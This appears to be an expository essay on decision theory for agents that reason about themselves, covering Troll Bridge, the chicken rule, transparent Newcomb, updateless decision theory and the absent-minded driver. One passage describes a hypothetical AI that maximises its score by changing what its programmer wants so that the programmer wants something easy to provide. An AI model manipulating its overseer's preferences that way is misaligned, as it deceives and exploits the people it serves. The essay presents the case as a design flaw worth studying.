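Reordering the proof search cannot repair modal UDT in general. Suppose one world pays an agent A only if PA proves that A outputs 1, and another pays only if PA proves that A outputs 2. A program that always outputs 1 gets paid in the first world, and one that always outputs 2 gets paid in the second. But if A's output depends on the world only through what PA can prove about it, A must fail in at least one of the two. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so A would find the same proofs in both worlds and give the same output. PA can prove this. To be paid in both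 worlds, A would have to provably output 1 in the first and 2 in the second. PA would then prove that the outputs differ and hence that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Do short proofs track real dependence?

Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about proof length as a way to do without playing chicken. Suppose the shortest proof of "if P, then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P, then not Q". The conjecture is that Q then really would follow if P were true. Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "really would follow" undefined, so that one convincing example could count against the conjecture.

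*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses this world program and agent:

```
U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        return 0
    return 5
A():
    if PA proves "if A() == 1, then U() == 10": return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so a program that just returned 1 would earn 10. But PA proves that if A outputs 1, the payoff is 0. Suppose, for a contradiction, that A outputs 1 and the payoff isn't 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0. Given its code, A can have output 1 only because PA proved "if A outputs 1, the payoff is 10". PA can prove that this proof exists, so it also proves that A outputs 1 and therefore that the payoff is 10. Since the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts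 its consistency.

PA doesn't prove "if A outputs 1, the payoff is 10". If it did, A would output 1, and PA would prove that the payoff is both 10 and 0. So A outputs 2 and earns 5. PA does prove "if A outputs 1, the payoff is 0", so the difference in proof length between the two conditionals is as large as it could be. By Garrabrant's test, the payoff would have been 0 if A had output 1. The test also implies that PA would have been inconsistent, but A's choice can't affect whether PA is consistent.

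In reply to the objection that our intuitions about such odd cases aren't worth much, *A Counterexample* points to the step from "A outputs 1" back to "A's search must have succeeded". The search causes the output, so this step reasons from an effect to its cause. That is valid logic, but it isn't how we work out what would happen if something were different. Setting a node in a causal graph cuts the arrows that lead into it, and nobody has a satisfactory equivalent for logic.

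The example also works when both conditionals have proofs. If A searches only for proofs up to some length n, the argument for the wrong payoff, 0, still works, and its length grows like the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove the intuitively correct conditional, that if A outputs 1, the payoff is 10. One proof traces A's run to show that A outputs 2, which makes the conditional vacuously true. But every proof of this conditional must be longer than n, because A would otherwise have found it and output 1.

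A group at a later workshop defined a distance between statements based on proof length and used it to revive the conjecture. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* presents the new version, but the paper now opens with a notice that this version also fails.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents the same difficulty as a story, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

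```
U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

A looks for proofs of what each option pays and takes the option with the highest provable payoff. If it finds nothing, it doesn't cross. Let B be the statement "if A crosses, the payoff is −10". The argument goes:

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that A crosses.
2. A's code lets it cross only if PA has proved that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
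3. Combined with B, this proves that A doesn't cross.
4. PA then also proves "if A crosses, the payoff is 10", because the "if" part is false, and PA can check that it has proved this. A crosses whenever there is such a proof, so PA proves that A crosses.
5. PA has proved a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B. A then compares −10 for crossing with 0 for the stream, so it doesn't cross. A program that simply crossed would earn 10.

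A commenter noticed that Demski's presentation applies Löb's theorem while supposing that A crosses, which isn't valid in general. The version above avoids this error by dropping that supposition before applying the theorem.

Demski doesn't object to A's decision in this version. A acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But Demski finds it crazy that A is certain the bridge would explode. A should be unsure, but it reasons as if walking across a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

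The agent's situation closely parallels that of the gum-chewer from earlier. The agent might have a hidden fault that would both make it cross and lead to the explosion, so it refuses to cross, much as a person might refuse gum because chewing it would be a sign of the gene. Demski concludes that such agents treat their own actions as observations, which is the basic idea of evidential decision theory.

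Demski's second version shows that an agent that weighs probabilities does no better, even though it could accept a small risk. If it gives probability q to an explosion, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q on average, so it should cross whenever q is below one half. The agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. It again follows the chicken rule, taking any option to which it gives probability 0. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected payoff and stays off the bridge if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

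Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. Since crossing looked worse, only the chicken rule could have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge. A proof of B would again make B true, so B is provable and the agent never crosses.

The size of the loss makes no difference to this argument. If the explosion meant a loss of 0.000001 instead of 10, crossing would be worth the risk unless the agent was almost certain of disaster. The agent still refuses to cross, because it is completely certain. Demski thinks the agent is plainly mistaken in this case, rather than reaching a sensible decision by odd reasoning.

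### Is the agent making a mistake?

A commenter called Gurkenglas thought that the first agent's reasoning sounded sane when put in ordinary words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved that it is consistent, which means that it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up.

Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so the move must be bad. This reasoning is crazy, because the player should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is stupid.

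The commenter didn't accept the comparison, arguing that a rule of thumb against risking the queen is useful when the player has only some evidence for the checkmate. The commenter added that someone whose skill varies from day to day is right to avoid moves that need good play afterwards. Demski conceded both points and narrowed the objection to a circular case, in which the move looks stupid only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow only because the move is stupid. Demski also allowed that the agent that relies on proofs may be closer to the sane player than to the circular one. This defense doesn't apply to the agent that weighs probabilities, since it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

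Others defended the agent's beliefs. One commenter argued that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, because if a program with this code crosses, PA is inconsistent. Another agreed that someone watching the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but thought the agent shouldn't use the observer's conditional to decide. The second diagnosis seems best. An observer can reason from the crossing back to the fault that must have caused it, but the agent is still choosing, and its choice doesn't affect whether PA is consistent. If we replace A's output with x in the world program, the line about PA stays the same, and an agent that trusts PA crosses.

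Another commenter, Stuart, criticized the troll's definition of a dumb reason, pointing out that the proof fails if A crosses by default instead of staying off the bridge. Demski replied by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when A falls back on its default. This makes the proof work again, but the troll then depends more and more on the details of A's code. Demski concedes that the problem may be too hard and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

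Demski is less willing to give up the chicken rule. Every version of the problem depends on some form of this rule, but agents without it are misled by the original spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

### Probabilities and practice

Both troll arguments so far involve agents that respect every proof. Real agents don't know all the consequences of their beliefs, and they can be unsure of their own output because they haven't computed it yet. Benson-Tilsen's paper ends by recommending a theory of this kind of uncertainty, since an agent that is unsure which option it will take can condition on each of them without dividing by zero.

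One such theory is logical induction, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them and improves those probabilities over time. An agent can use it to estimate the payoff of each option, given that it takes that option. But as the agent gets better at predicting itself, it gives very low probabilities to the options it rejects, and it may have almost no experience from which to estimate their payoffs.

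The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent takes a random option with some small probability ε. An exploring agent would sometimes cross the bridge, and one might expect it to find out that the bridge is safe. Demski argues that the troll should blow up the bridge on those occasions, because crossing at random isn't crossing for a good reason. This sounds like cheating, but exploration and the chicken rule have a lot in common:

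| Rule | When the agent takes option a regardless of its payoff |
|---|---|
| Original chicken rule | It proves that it won't take a |
| Chicken rule for probabilities | Its probability of taking a is 0 |
| Chicken rule with a margin | Its probability of taking a is below ε |
| Forced exploration | At random, with probability ε |

Each rule keeps the agent from ruling out an option completely, so it has a basis for estimating that option's value. The proof also applies here, because if the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and then crosses, it must be exploring or playing chicken, and the bridge explodes in both cases.

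According to Demski, an agent that explores and uses logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, before it notices the proof and never again crosses by choice. Demski asserts this result without including its proof, so it is less secure than the others.

An agent that learns only from rewards, and never reasons about proofs, isn't trapped in the same way. If it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, the troll punishes it every time, and it never learns that the bridge can be safe. Demski doesn't count this as a failure of reasoning, since it is sensible to avoid something that has hurt you every time.

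Demski's preferred approach, described in the comments, borrows from such agents. The agent learns the payoffs of its options from experience and doesn't let a proof overrule what it has learned. After many safe crossings, it expects the next one to be safe, even if it could prove "if I cross, the payoff is −10". The drawback is that its expectations no longer agree with everything it can prove. Demski thinks any solution must have this drawback, because an agent whose expectations agree with every proof will fail at the bridge.

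Another commenter suggested letting the agent stop thinking when further thought would do harm, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof. Demski objected that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other estimates were any good. Returning to earlier beliefs also fails if someone rewards one action and punishes all others, but only when the agent has discovered the scheme. An agent that discovers the scheme and then deliberately forgets it is still punished, because it no longer knows which action to take.

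*Counterfactual Induction* combines logical induction with proof length. It replaces ordinary conditional probability with a measure based on short proofs, so an agent gets definite answers about impossible situations. The answers are what the post calls "valuations", which are more general than ordinary probabilities. These answers can still be wrong. Eisenstat's example was originally an argument against proof length, and Demski regards proof-length methods as generalised chicken rules that have the same problem at the bridge.

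### Changing the meaning of "if"

All these repairs keep the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, and are meant to stop the agent from misusing it. In a discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a reader argued that this conditional was the sole cause of the problem. The reader said people had substituted the logical "if" for the counterfactual "if" because they already had tools for finding proofs, and that the substitute's limits were unsurprising. On this view, almost any other formal system would avoid spurious counterfactuals, so avoiding them is only a small point in a system's favor.

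The post's author replied that the five-and-ten problem also troubles agents that condition on their own choice, and the reader conceded that the problem was broader than they had realised. The author's proposal uses linear logic, which limits how often a proof may use each premise. It aims to model an agent that has real choices and also believes that a particular program determines them. The author meant it to explain how choice and determinism fit together, and discussed the five-and-ten problem only in an appendix.

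The author also saw a problem with causal decision theory, which handles the two bills easily but requires the agent to imagine physically impossible events. A demon that searched for violations of physics and destroyed the universe when it found one would make every option look catastrophic except the one the agent actually takes. Like the troll, this demon punishes the agent for something that never happens but that the agent has to imagine to compare its options.

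Philosophers also debate conditionals whose "if" part is impossible. On David Lewis's 1973 account, all such conditionals are true, and Timothy Williamson has defended that view. That view doesn't help an agent whose code makes it take the $5, because every claim about what it would have got by taking the $10 is true. Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 to add impossible worlds, so that some of these conditionals can be true and others false. The debate continues in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). To use impossible worlds in a decision, an agent would need to know which to consult, since there is one where A takes the $10 and arithmetic stays intact and another where A takes the $10 because arithmetic has failed.

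## What if the equation has no solution, or more than one?

An agent doesn't need proofs to make its output depend on itself. It only has to see the prediction before it chooses. Suppose the predictor P writes its prediction on a card, and the agent reads the card and follows one of these procedures:

```
Obedient(card): return card
Contrary(card): return 3 - card
```

An output of 1 still means taking one box and 2 means taking both, so 3 − card is the option the card doesn't name. If P's prediction x is correct for the obedient agent, then x = x. Both options satisfy this consistency equation, so it has two solutions. If x is correct for the contrary agent, then x = 3 − x, which has no solution among the options because it requires x = 1.5.

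### When any answer is correct

Read the Sequences' *Morality as Fixed Computation* illustrates the equation x = x with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. The other works out what it will display after those keys are pressed. Whatever it displays is the correct answer to its own question, whether that is 5 or 42. If it tried to find the answer by running itself, it would never finish, so the number it displays has to come from somewhere else in its design.

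Two programs that copy each other leave their moves undetermined in the same way. Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, A and B each return whatever the other returns. Mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each, are both consistent with these instructions. As with the simulating programs in the first section, the line of code that ends the recursion determines which outcome they get.

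### Is x = x harmless?

In 2012, a commenter on the second post of orthonormal's *Decision Theories* argued that substituting turns the circularity orthonormal had warned about into an equation with x on both sides, and that this failure is benign because it just gives x = x. Orthonormal replied with the example of the odd calculator, agreeing that some circular reasoning is harmless but arguing that the naive decision theory from the first post is a malignant case.

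They were partly talking about different agents, because the commenter had at first taken the calculator as a criticism of substitution. Still, each is right under certain conditions.

The commenter is right if the agent sets x itself and each value of x has a payoff that doesn't depend on which value the agent will choose. In the original Newcomb's problem, the requirement that the prediction match the act becomes x = x after substitution, so it excludes neither option. The agent then chooses by comparing the payoffs, U(1) = 1,000,000 and U(2) = 1,000.

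Orthonormal is right if the agent's estimates of the payoffs change with its output. In the five-and-ten problem, the naive agent may value the $10 bill at 0 only because it is going to take the $5, so taking the $5, the worse choice, looks best to the agent.

The decision procedure also has to maximise over x. The obedient agent leaves x free too, but it copies the card without comparing payoffs. It gets $1,000,000 if the predictor writes 1 and $1,000 if the predictor writes 2. Either prediction is correct, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't help the agent.

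The commenter also suggested stating requirements for the calculator's output and solving for the number that meets them. This works for x = 2 + 3 because x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. But a designer who can already compute the right-hand side has an ordinary calculator and doesn't need the odd one.

Even when the payoffs settle x, the result can be bad if the agent can change the standard that determines them. Read the Sequences uses the calculators to explain a flaw in an AI designed to do whatever its programmer wants. Suppose the AI scores 20 for providing 20 units of X when the programmer weakly wants X, and 60 for providing 30 units of Y when the programmer strongly wants Y. The programmer starts out weakly wanting X, which is hard to get, while Y is as easy to get as iron atoms. The AI then scores best by making the programmer strongly want Y. Whatever it provides becomes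 what the programmer wants, just as whatever the odd calculator displays becomes the correct answer.

### An agent that does the opposite

Contrary procedures are easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one.

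Such a box can exist in a world with deterministic laws. This seems to conflict with Laplace's claim in 1814 that an intelligence could predict everything if it knew the laws and the position and momentum of every particle. But if this intelligence has to tell the box its prediction, the prediction will be wrong whenever the box works properly. Ismael points out that more time or computing power wouldn't help, because the box acts after it receives the prediction.

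The intelligence may still know exactly what the box will do. If it plans to tell the box "green", it can write the correct prediction, "red", on a slip of paper beforehand and keep the slip away from the box. But no prediction that the box reads can be correct.

The philosopher Michael Scriven, whose 1965 paper drew replies from David Lewis and others, considered a device that doesn't need anyone to tell it the prediction. It has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation, and does the opposite of the result. As a program, it takes one line:

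```
A(): return 3 - P(A)
```

Suppose an agent A runs the predictor P on itself and then does the opposite, returning 2 if P(A) returns 1 and 1 if P(A) returns 2. Then P either gives a wrong answer about A or never answers. The usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable works in much the same way. But A can only do this if it has enough time to finish P's calculation. If P has the larger time budget, A runs out of time and falls back on some default, which P can predict.

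Ismael resolves the puzzle about Laplace by arguing that the laws determine the future only from the total state of the world, and that nothing inside the world can establish that its information is complete. This doesn't solve the problem for P in the one-line program, because P can have the complete code of A, including the copy of P inside it, and still have no correct answer to give. Random choice could restore a solution, since swapping the two options leaves a 50% chance of each unchanged, but the procedures here are deterministic.

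### Newcomb's problem with a transparent box

A predictor can reveal its prediction without a card. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in the second box and so learns what the predictor expects.

The agent now needs a policy that specifies what it does on each possible observation. It might see a full box or an empty one and has two options in each case, so there are four policies. The results of these policies depend on which of two similar-sounding rules the predictor follows. Under the actual-choice rule, the box is full if and only if the agent actually takes one box. Under the full-box rule, which Drescher's version uses, the box is full if and only if the agent *would* take one box on seeing it full.

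```
Actual-choice rule:  box = full if A(box)  == 1, otherwise empty
Full-box rule:       box = full if A(full) == 1, otherwise empty
```

In the actual-choice rule, "box" appears on both sides, so this is a consistency equation. To solve it, we try each possible content of the box for each policy:

| Policy | Can the box be full? | Can the box be empty? | Consistent payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | Yes | No, the agent takes one | $1,000,000 |
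| Always both | No, the agent takes both | Yes | $1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | Yes | Yes | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | No, the agent takes both | No, the agent takes one | None |

The obedient agent here takes one box if the big box is full and both if it is empty, and the contrary agent does the reverse. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that because of the contrary policy, no predictor can follow the actual-choice rule for every possible agent.

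*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that the root of the problem isn't causation, and so isn't a causal loop in which the contents of the second box cause the choice and the choice determines the contents. The problem remains if we claim only a statistical relationship, that the second box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where it takes both. This claim is false of the contrary agent, which takes one box only when the second box is empty.

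In the full-box rule, "box" appears only on the left. The predictor asks for one entry in the agent's table, and that entry settles the contents:

| Policy | Box | Payoff, perfect predictor | Average payoff, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | Full | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always both | Empty | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | Full | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Both if full, one if empty | Empty | $0 | $10,010 |

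Every policy now has exactly one outcome. With a perfect predictor, "always one" and "one if full, both if empty" tie for best. If the predictor's mistakes leave the box empty 1% of the time, the second policy averages $10 more because it collects the $1,000 in those cases.

The actual-choice rule is incomplete, but it can be completed by specifying what the predictor does when there is no consistent way to fill the box, or more than one. Suppose the predictor's program first checks whether a full box would be consistent, then whether an empty box would be, and leaves the box empty if neither is. The obedient agent gets $1,000,000. The contrary agent finds an empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing, so the predictor has made a mistake. All four policies then have the same payoffs as under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor. If the program checks the empty box first, the obedient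 agent gets $1,000 instead.

So the agent can't use a single x for both A(full) and A(empty), because it would then be able to compare only the two policies that ignore the contents of the box. The placeholder has to be the whole policy, and the world program has to return a payoff for each one. Under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, the payoff equation is

U(f, e) = 1,000,000 if f = 1; 1,000 if f = 2 and e = 2; 0 if f = 2 and e = 1

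where f is the output on seeing a full box and e is the output on seeing an empty one.

Two observations may not be enough, either. Arbital describes an agent that has until the end of the day to choose and resolves to take one box only if the stock market rises that day. If the predictor is reliable even about this agent, a full box is a forecast that the market will rise, and the agent can make a fortune by trading on it. Whoever sets the problem has to specify what happens for policies like this or restrict what a policy may depend on.

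### Responses to things that never happen

If the predictor is perfect and uses the full-box rule, an agent that always takes both boxes never sees a full box. Its table still has an entry for that case, which raises the question of what the entry means.

A similar difficulty arises in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the agent will pay him once they reach town. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* considers an agent that never pays in town. A perfect predictor never takes such an agent there, so supposing that it is in town contradicts the rest of the story, and every statement follows from a contradiction. If the driver picks up non-payers by mistake even 0.01% of the time, the supposition seems to make sense again. Arbital likewise stipulates that the predictor in the transparent problem could be wrong,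 so that an agent facing a full box doesn't have to reason about seeing something impossible.

Policies remove the need for such mistakes. In *Perfect Predictor*, Chris_Leong distinguishes an inconsistent situation from an input that represents one. Nobody can say what an agent would do in a situation that can't exist, but A(full) is a program call with a definite output. Under the full-box rule, the predictor uses that output whether or not the box ends up full.

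A commenter in *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* also sees no special problem with perfect predictors. For an agent that substitutes actions or whole policies for itself, a perfect predictor is just another place where the agent occurs.

### Choosing a whole table

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the best-known theory on which an agent chooses a policy, although its first version didn't quite do so. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai describes an agent that receives an input X containing everything it remembers and observes. The agent finds each place where the world programs it cares about call its procedure, or an equivalent one, with input X. It then picks the output for X that gives the highest average payoff across all the programs.

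The agent keeps the programs that X seems to rule out. If a program's payoff doesn't depend on the output for X, it adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice. But a program in which the agent never receives X can still affect the choice if it contains a predictor that works out what the agent would do on receiving X.

Dai's example is called counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Assuming the predictor is right, the final balances are:

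| Output on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads. An agent that first updated on heads would compare paying $0 with paying $100 and refuse.

This version still chooses one entry of the table at a time, and Dai found a case in which that fails. Someone copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and lets each choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, by symmetry both options pay nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options pay $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

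In Dai's revision, from February 2010, each copy sets its number aside and compares complete tables:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies go through the tables in the same order and keep the first of the best ones, which assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. Each copy then looks up the entry for its own number, and they collect $10 each.

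An example in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows that the old version can fail even without a tie. The agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. A predictor simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets the money only if the two requests match. An agent that chooses one entry at a time must assign some probability q to its other request being for $20. Asking for $20 is then worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so it asks for $10 whenever q is below one third.

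If the agent has this low estimate on both sides of the coin, it asks for $10 both times, which makes the estimate accurate. Orthonormal worried about this kind of x = x, where a poor choice confirms the belief behind it. An agent that compares whole tables finds that "$20 both times" pays $20, "$10 both times" pays $10, and the mixed tables pay nothing, so it asks for $20.

Comparing tables takes more work. With m actions and n possible observations, the agent has m choices for each observation, so there are mⁿ policies. Two actions and two observations give the four policies in the transparent problem. Three actions and ten observations give 59,049. An agent with two actions that observes the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible observations, and the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits.

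The agent can often avoid this. If the payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on just one entry, the agent can choose the best action for each observation separately and needs to evaluate only m × n cases. The coin example can't be split up this way because its payoff depends on whether two entries match.

### Should an agent that can see the money still care about the empty box?

An agent that chooses by policy leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million, as Fiona did. An evidential agent takes both boxes here, although it takes only one in the original problem. According to Arbital, this is because it can already see what the box contains, so taking only one box can't give it any further good news about the contents.

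The objection to the policy view is that observations ought to matter. The averages in the table give weight to cases that an agent who sees a full box knows it isn't in. Schwarz objected to Fiona's choice on similar grounds. Paying the $100 in counterfactual mugging is even harder to accept, because the agent can no longer gain anything by it.

Someone who makes this objection can still accept the table of policies. They need it to know what the predictor will do, and they can agree that an agent would be better off with a policy of taking one box. They deny only that the agent should choose based on the table's averages after it has seen the box.

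LessWrong replies in defense of UDT that agents who update conflict with their earlier selves. A causal or evidential agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, but if asked early enough, it would have wanted to commit to paying. UDT avoids this conflict because the agent acts as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

But it isn't always sensible to act as though one had made a useful commitment. Barnett defends choosing by policy in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, but offers a counterexample to this principle. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. Registering and then joining would have gained the agent $50, so it was rational to register. The agent can't remember whether it did, and thinks the probability is p. The expected gain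 from joining now, in dollars, is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so the agent should join only if p is at least one half.

Barnett thinks that a carefully stated policy theory can give the same answer, and substitution suggests how. If the same procedure made last year's decision, the agent should replace that decision with a placeholder too, and will then find that "register, then join" is the best policy. If the decision may have come from something else, such as forgetfulness, then p is a constant and the agent should not replace it. A predictor that consults the agent's table differs from a forgotten form because its prediction depends on the procedure.

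Barnett concedes that refusing to condition on one's observations is counterintuitive, but argues that an agent must refuse in order to take proper account of predictors, and that refusing is a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances. The thesis also responds to a separate complaint, that an agent controls its acts and not its policy, by pointing out that whoever can choose an act in every situation has in effect chosen a policy. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about the full box, because an agent looking at a full box needs only one entry of its table, and everyone agrees that it controls that entry.

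An agent can also reach the same choice without ignoring the observation. LessWrong's discussion of counterfactual mugging mentions that an agent might be unsure whether it is the real agent or the one inside the predictor's simulation. In the transparent problem, suppose the agent gives probability s to being simulated and cares about the real agent's payoff. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. If it is simulated, taking one box fills the real box and gains the real agent at least $999,000. Taking one box is better whenever s is above one in a thousand, and even a causal decision theorist can accept this calculation. But this argument gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 if the predictor made its forecast without running a simulation.

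## What changes when the procedure can choose at random?

In the 2012 comments on *Decision Theories*, the commenter who had defended substitution warned that an agent with a random number generator can make the substitution invalid, so it should work out the problem both with and without it. Orthonormal wasn't sure what this meant, and the commenter gave no example, but a single coin is enough to show the difficulty.

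Suppose A just tosses a coin and returns 1 on heads and 2 on tails, and the predictor P runs A to see what it does. P's run has its own coin toss, so the prediction differs from the act half the time, even though P ran exactly the right program. This means a single variable x can't stand for the output of both calls to A.

A random program is a deterministic program with one more input, the random number r. P runs A(U, r₁) and the agent runs A(U, r₂), so the two calls have different inputs. Both calls have the same probability q of returning 1. The placeholder therefore has to be q, and each call becomes a separate draw that gives 1 with probability q.

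In Newcomb's problem this changes nothing. The opaque box is full with probability q, and the agent takes the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − q:

U(q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 + 999,000q

The average payoff is highest at q = 1, so the agent takes one box for certain. The payoff here is the sum of a part that depends on the prediction and a part that depends on the act, so its average is the same whether or not the two draws match.

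Other payoffs depend on both draws together. In the earlier game that pays two copies 10 each only if their moves differ, a fixed x earned them nothing. If each copy independently makes one of the moves with probability q, their moves differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so each gets 20q(1 − q) on average. At q = 1/2, that average is 5.

Randomness also changes an earlier result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, that A cooperates with its exact copy however much a lone defector earns. Let T be the lone defector's payoff and q the probability of cooperating. The average is

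U(q) = 3q² + Tq(1 − q) + (1 − q)²

With T = 5, each copy's average payoff rises until q = 1, so the copies cooperate. With T = 10, it is highest at q = 2/3, where each copy averages 3.67 instead of 3. With T = 5,000,000, the copies toss an almost fair coin and average about 1,250,001. Randomising raises the average payoff when T is above 6, twice what each copy gets from mutual cooperation. The copies would then do better by taking turns at defecting than by always cooperating, but since they have the same code and the same input, only chance can give them different roles.

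### The absent-minded driver

A driver sits in a bar late at night and plans his way home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded and knows it. At a junction he can't tell whether it is the first or the second, and he has no way to keep count. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced this problem, which has no predictor but still calls the same procedure twice:

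```
U():
    if A(junction) == exit: return 0
    if A(junction) == exit: return 4
    return 1
```

Both calls have the same input, so if A is deterministic, one x replaces both. Then U(exit) = 0 and U(continue) = 1. The driver can never get home, and the best he can do is continue to the motel.

Now let A continue with probability q and draw afresh at each junction. The driver gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so

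U(q) = 4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* finds the maximum by setting the slope, 4 − 6q, to zero. The best q is 2/3, and the trip is then worth 4/3.

| Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 |

The driver has to make a separate random choice at each junction. If he tosses one coin at the bar and follows the result at both junctions, he gets either 0 or 1, so his average payoff can't exceed 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following work by Isbell from 1957, that random choice can beat every fixed plan only in problems like this one, where an agent may meet the same decision twice on one path without being able to tell. Isbell had in mind an organisation that sends the same instructions to several agents who act at different times, rather than one person who forgets. Those agents are much like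 copies of one program.

### Should the driver change his mind at the junction?

The driver knew at the bar that he would reach a junction, so he learns nothing new when he reaches one. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that he may want to change his plan anyway.

Suppose first that he can't randomise and has planned to continue. He will pass both junctions, so when he reaches one, he gives a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Exiting is then worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. But if he exits at junctions, he never gets past the first one, where exiting is worth 0, so the probabilities that favoured exiting no longer hold.

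Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Let a be the probability that he is at the first junction, and suppose he can pick a new q for this junction and any later one. His expected payoff is

a(4q − 3q²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3q)

which is highest at q = (7a − 3)/(6a), as long as that isn't negative. Under the plan q = 2/3, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so a = 3/5. The best q is now 1/3, and he wants to exit twice as often as he planned to.

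A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should have different beliefs about where he is, which change the best q again. In general a = 1/(1 + q), and putting this into the formula gives a consistency equation:

q = 2/3 − q/2

The driver revises the probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, approaching the only fixed point, 4/9. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) attribute this answer, exiting with probability 5/9, to an approach described by Barton Lipman. Judged from the bar, its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than that of the original plan.

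Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. On their view, the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is, and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. If he is at the first junction, continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3q on average. If he is at the second, it loses him 3. With a = 1/(1 + q), the average gain is

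a(4 − 3q) − 3(1 − a) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

This is zero at q = 2/3, so a driver who planned well has no reason to change his plan. Below 2/3 he would rather continue, and above it he would rather exit.

The numerator of that fraction is the slope of the payoff equation, so here a consistency equation and the payoff equation have the same answer, unlike in Newcomb's problem. Both runs of the driver's procedure affect the same payoff, and he gives some probability to being in each of them. The agent at the end of the last section, who thought it might be inside the predictor's simulation, was in a similar position.

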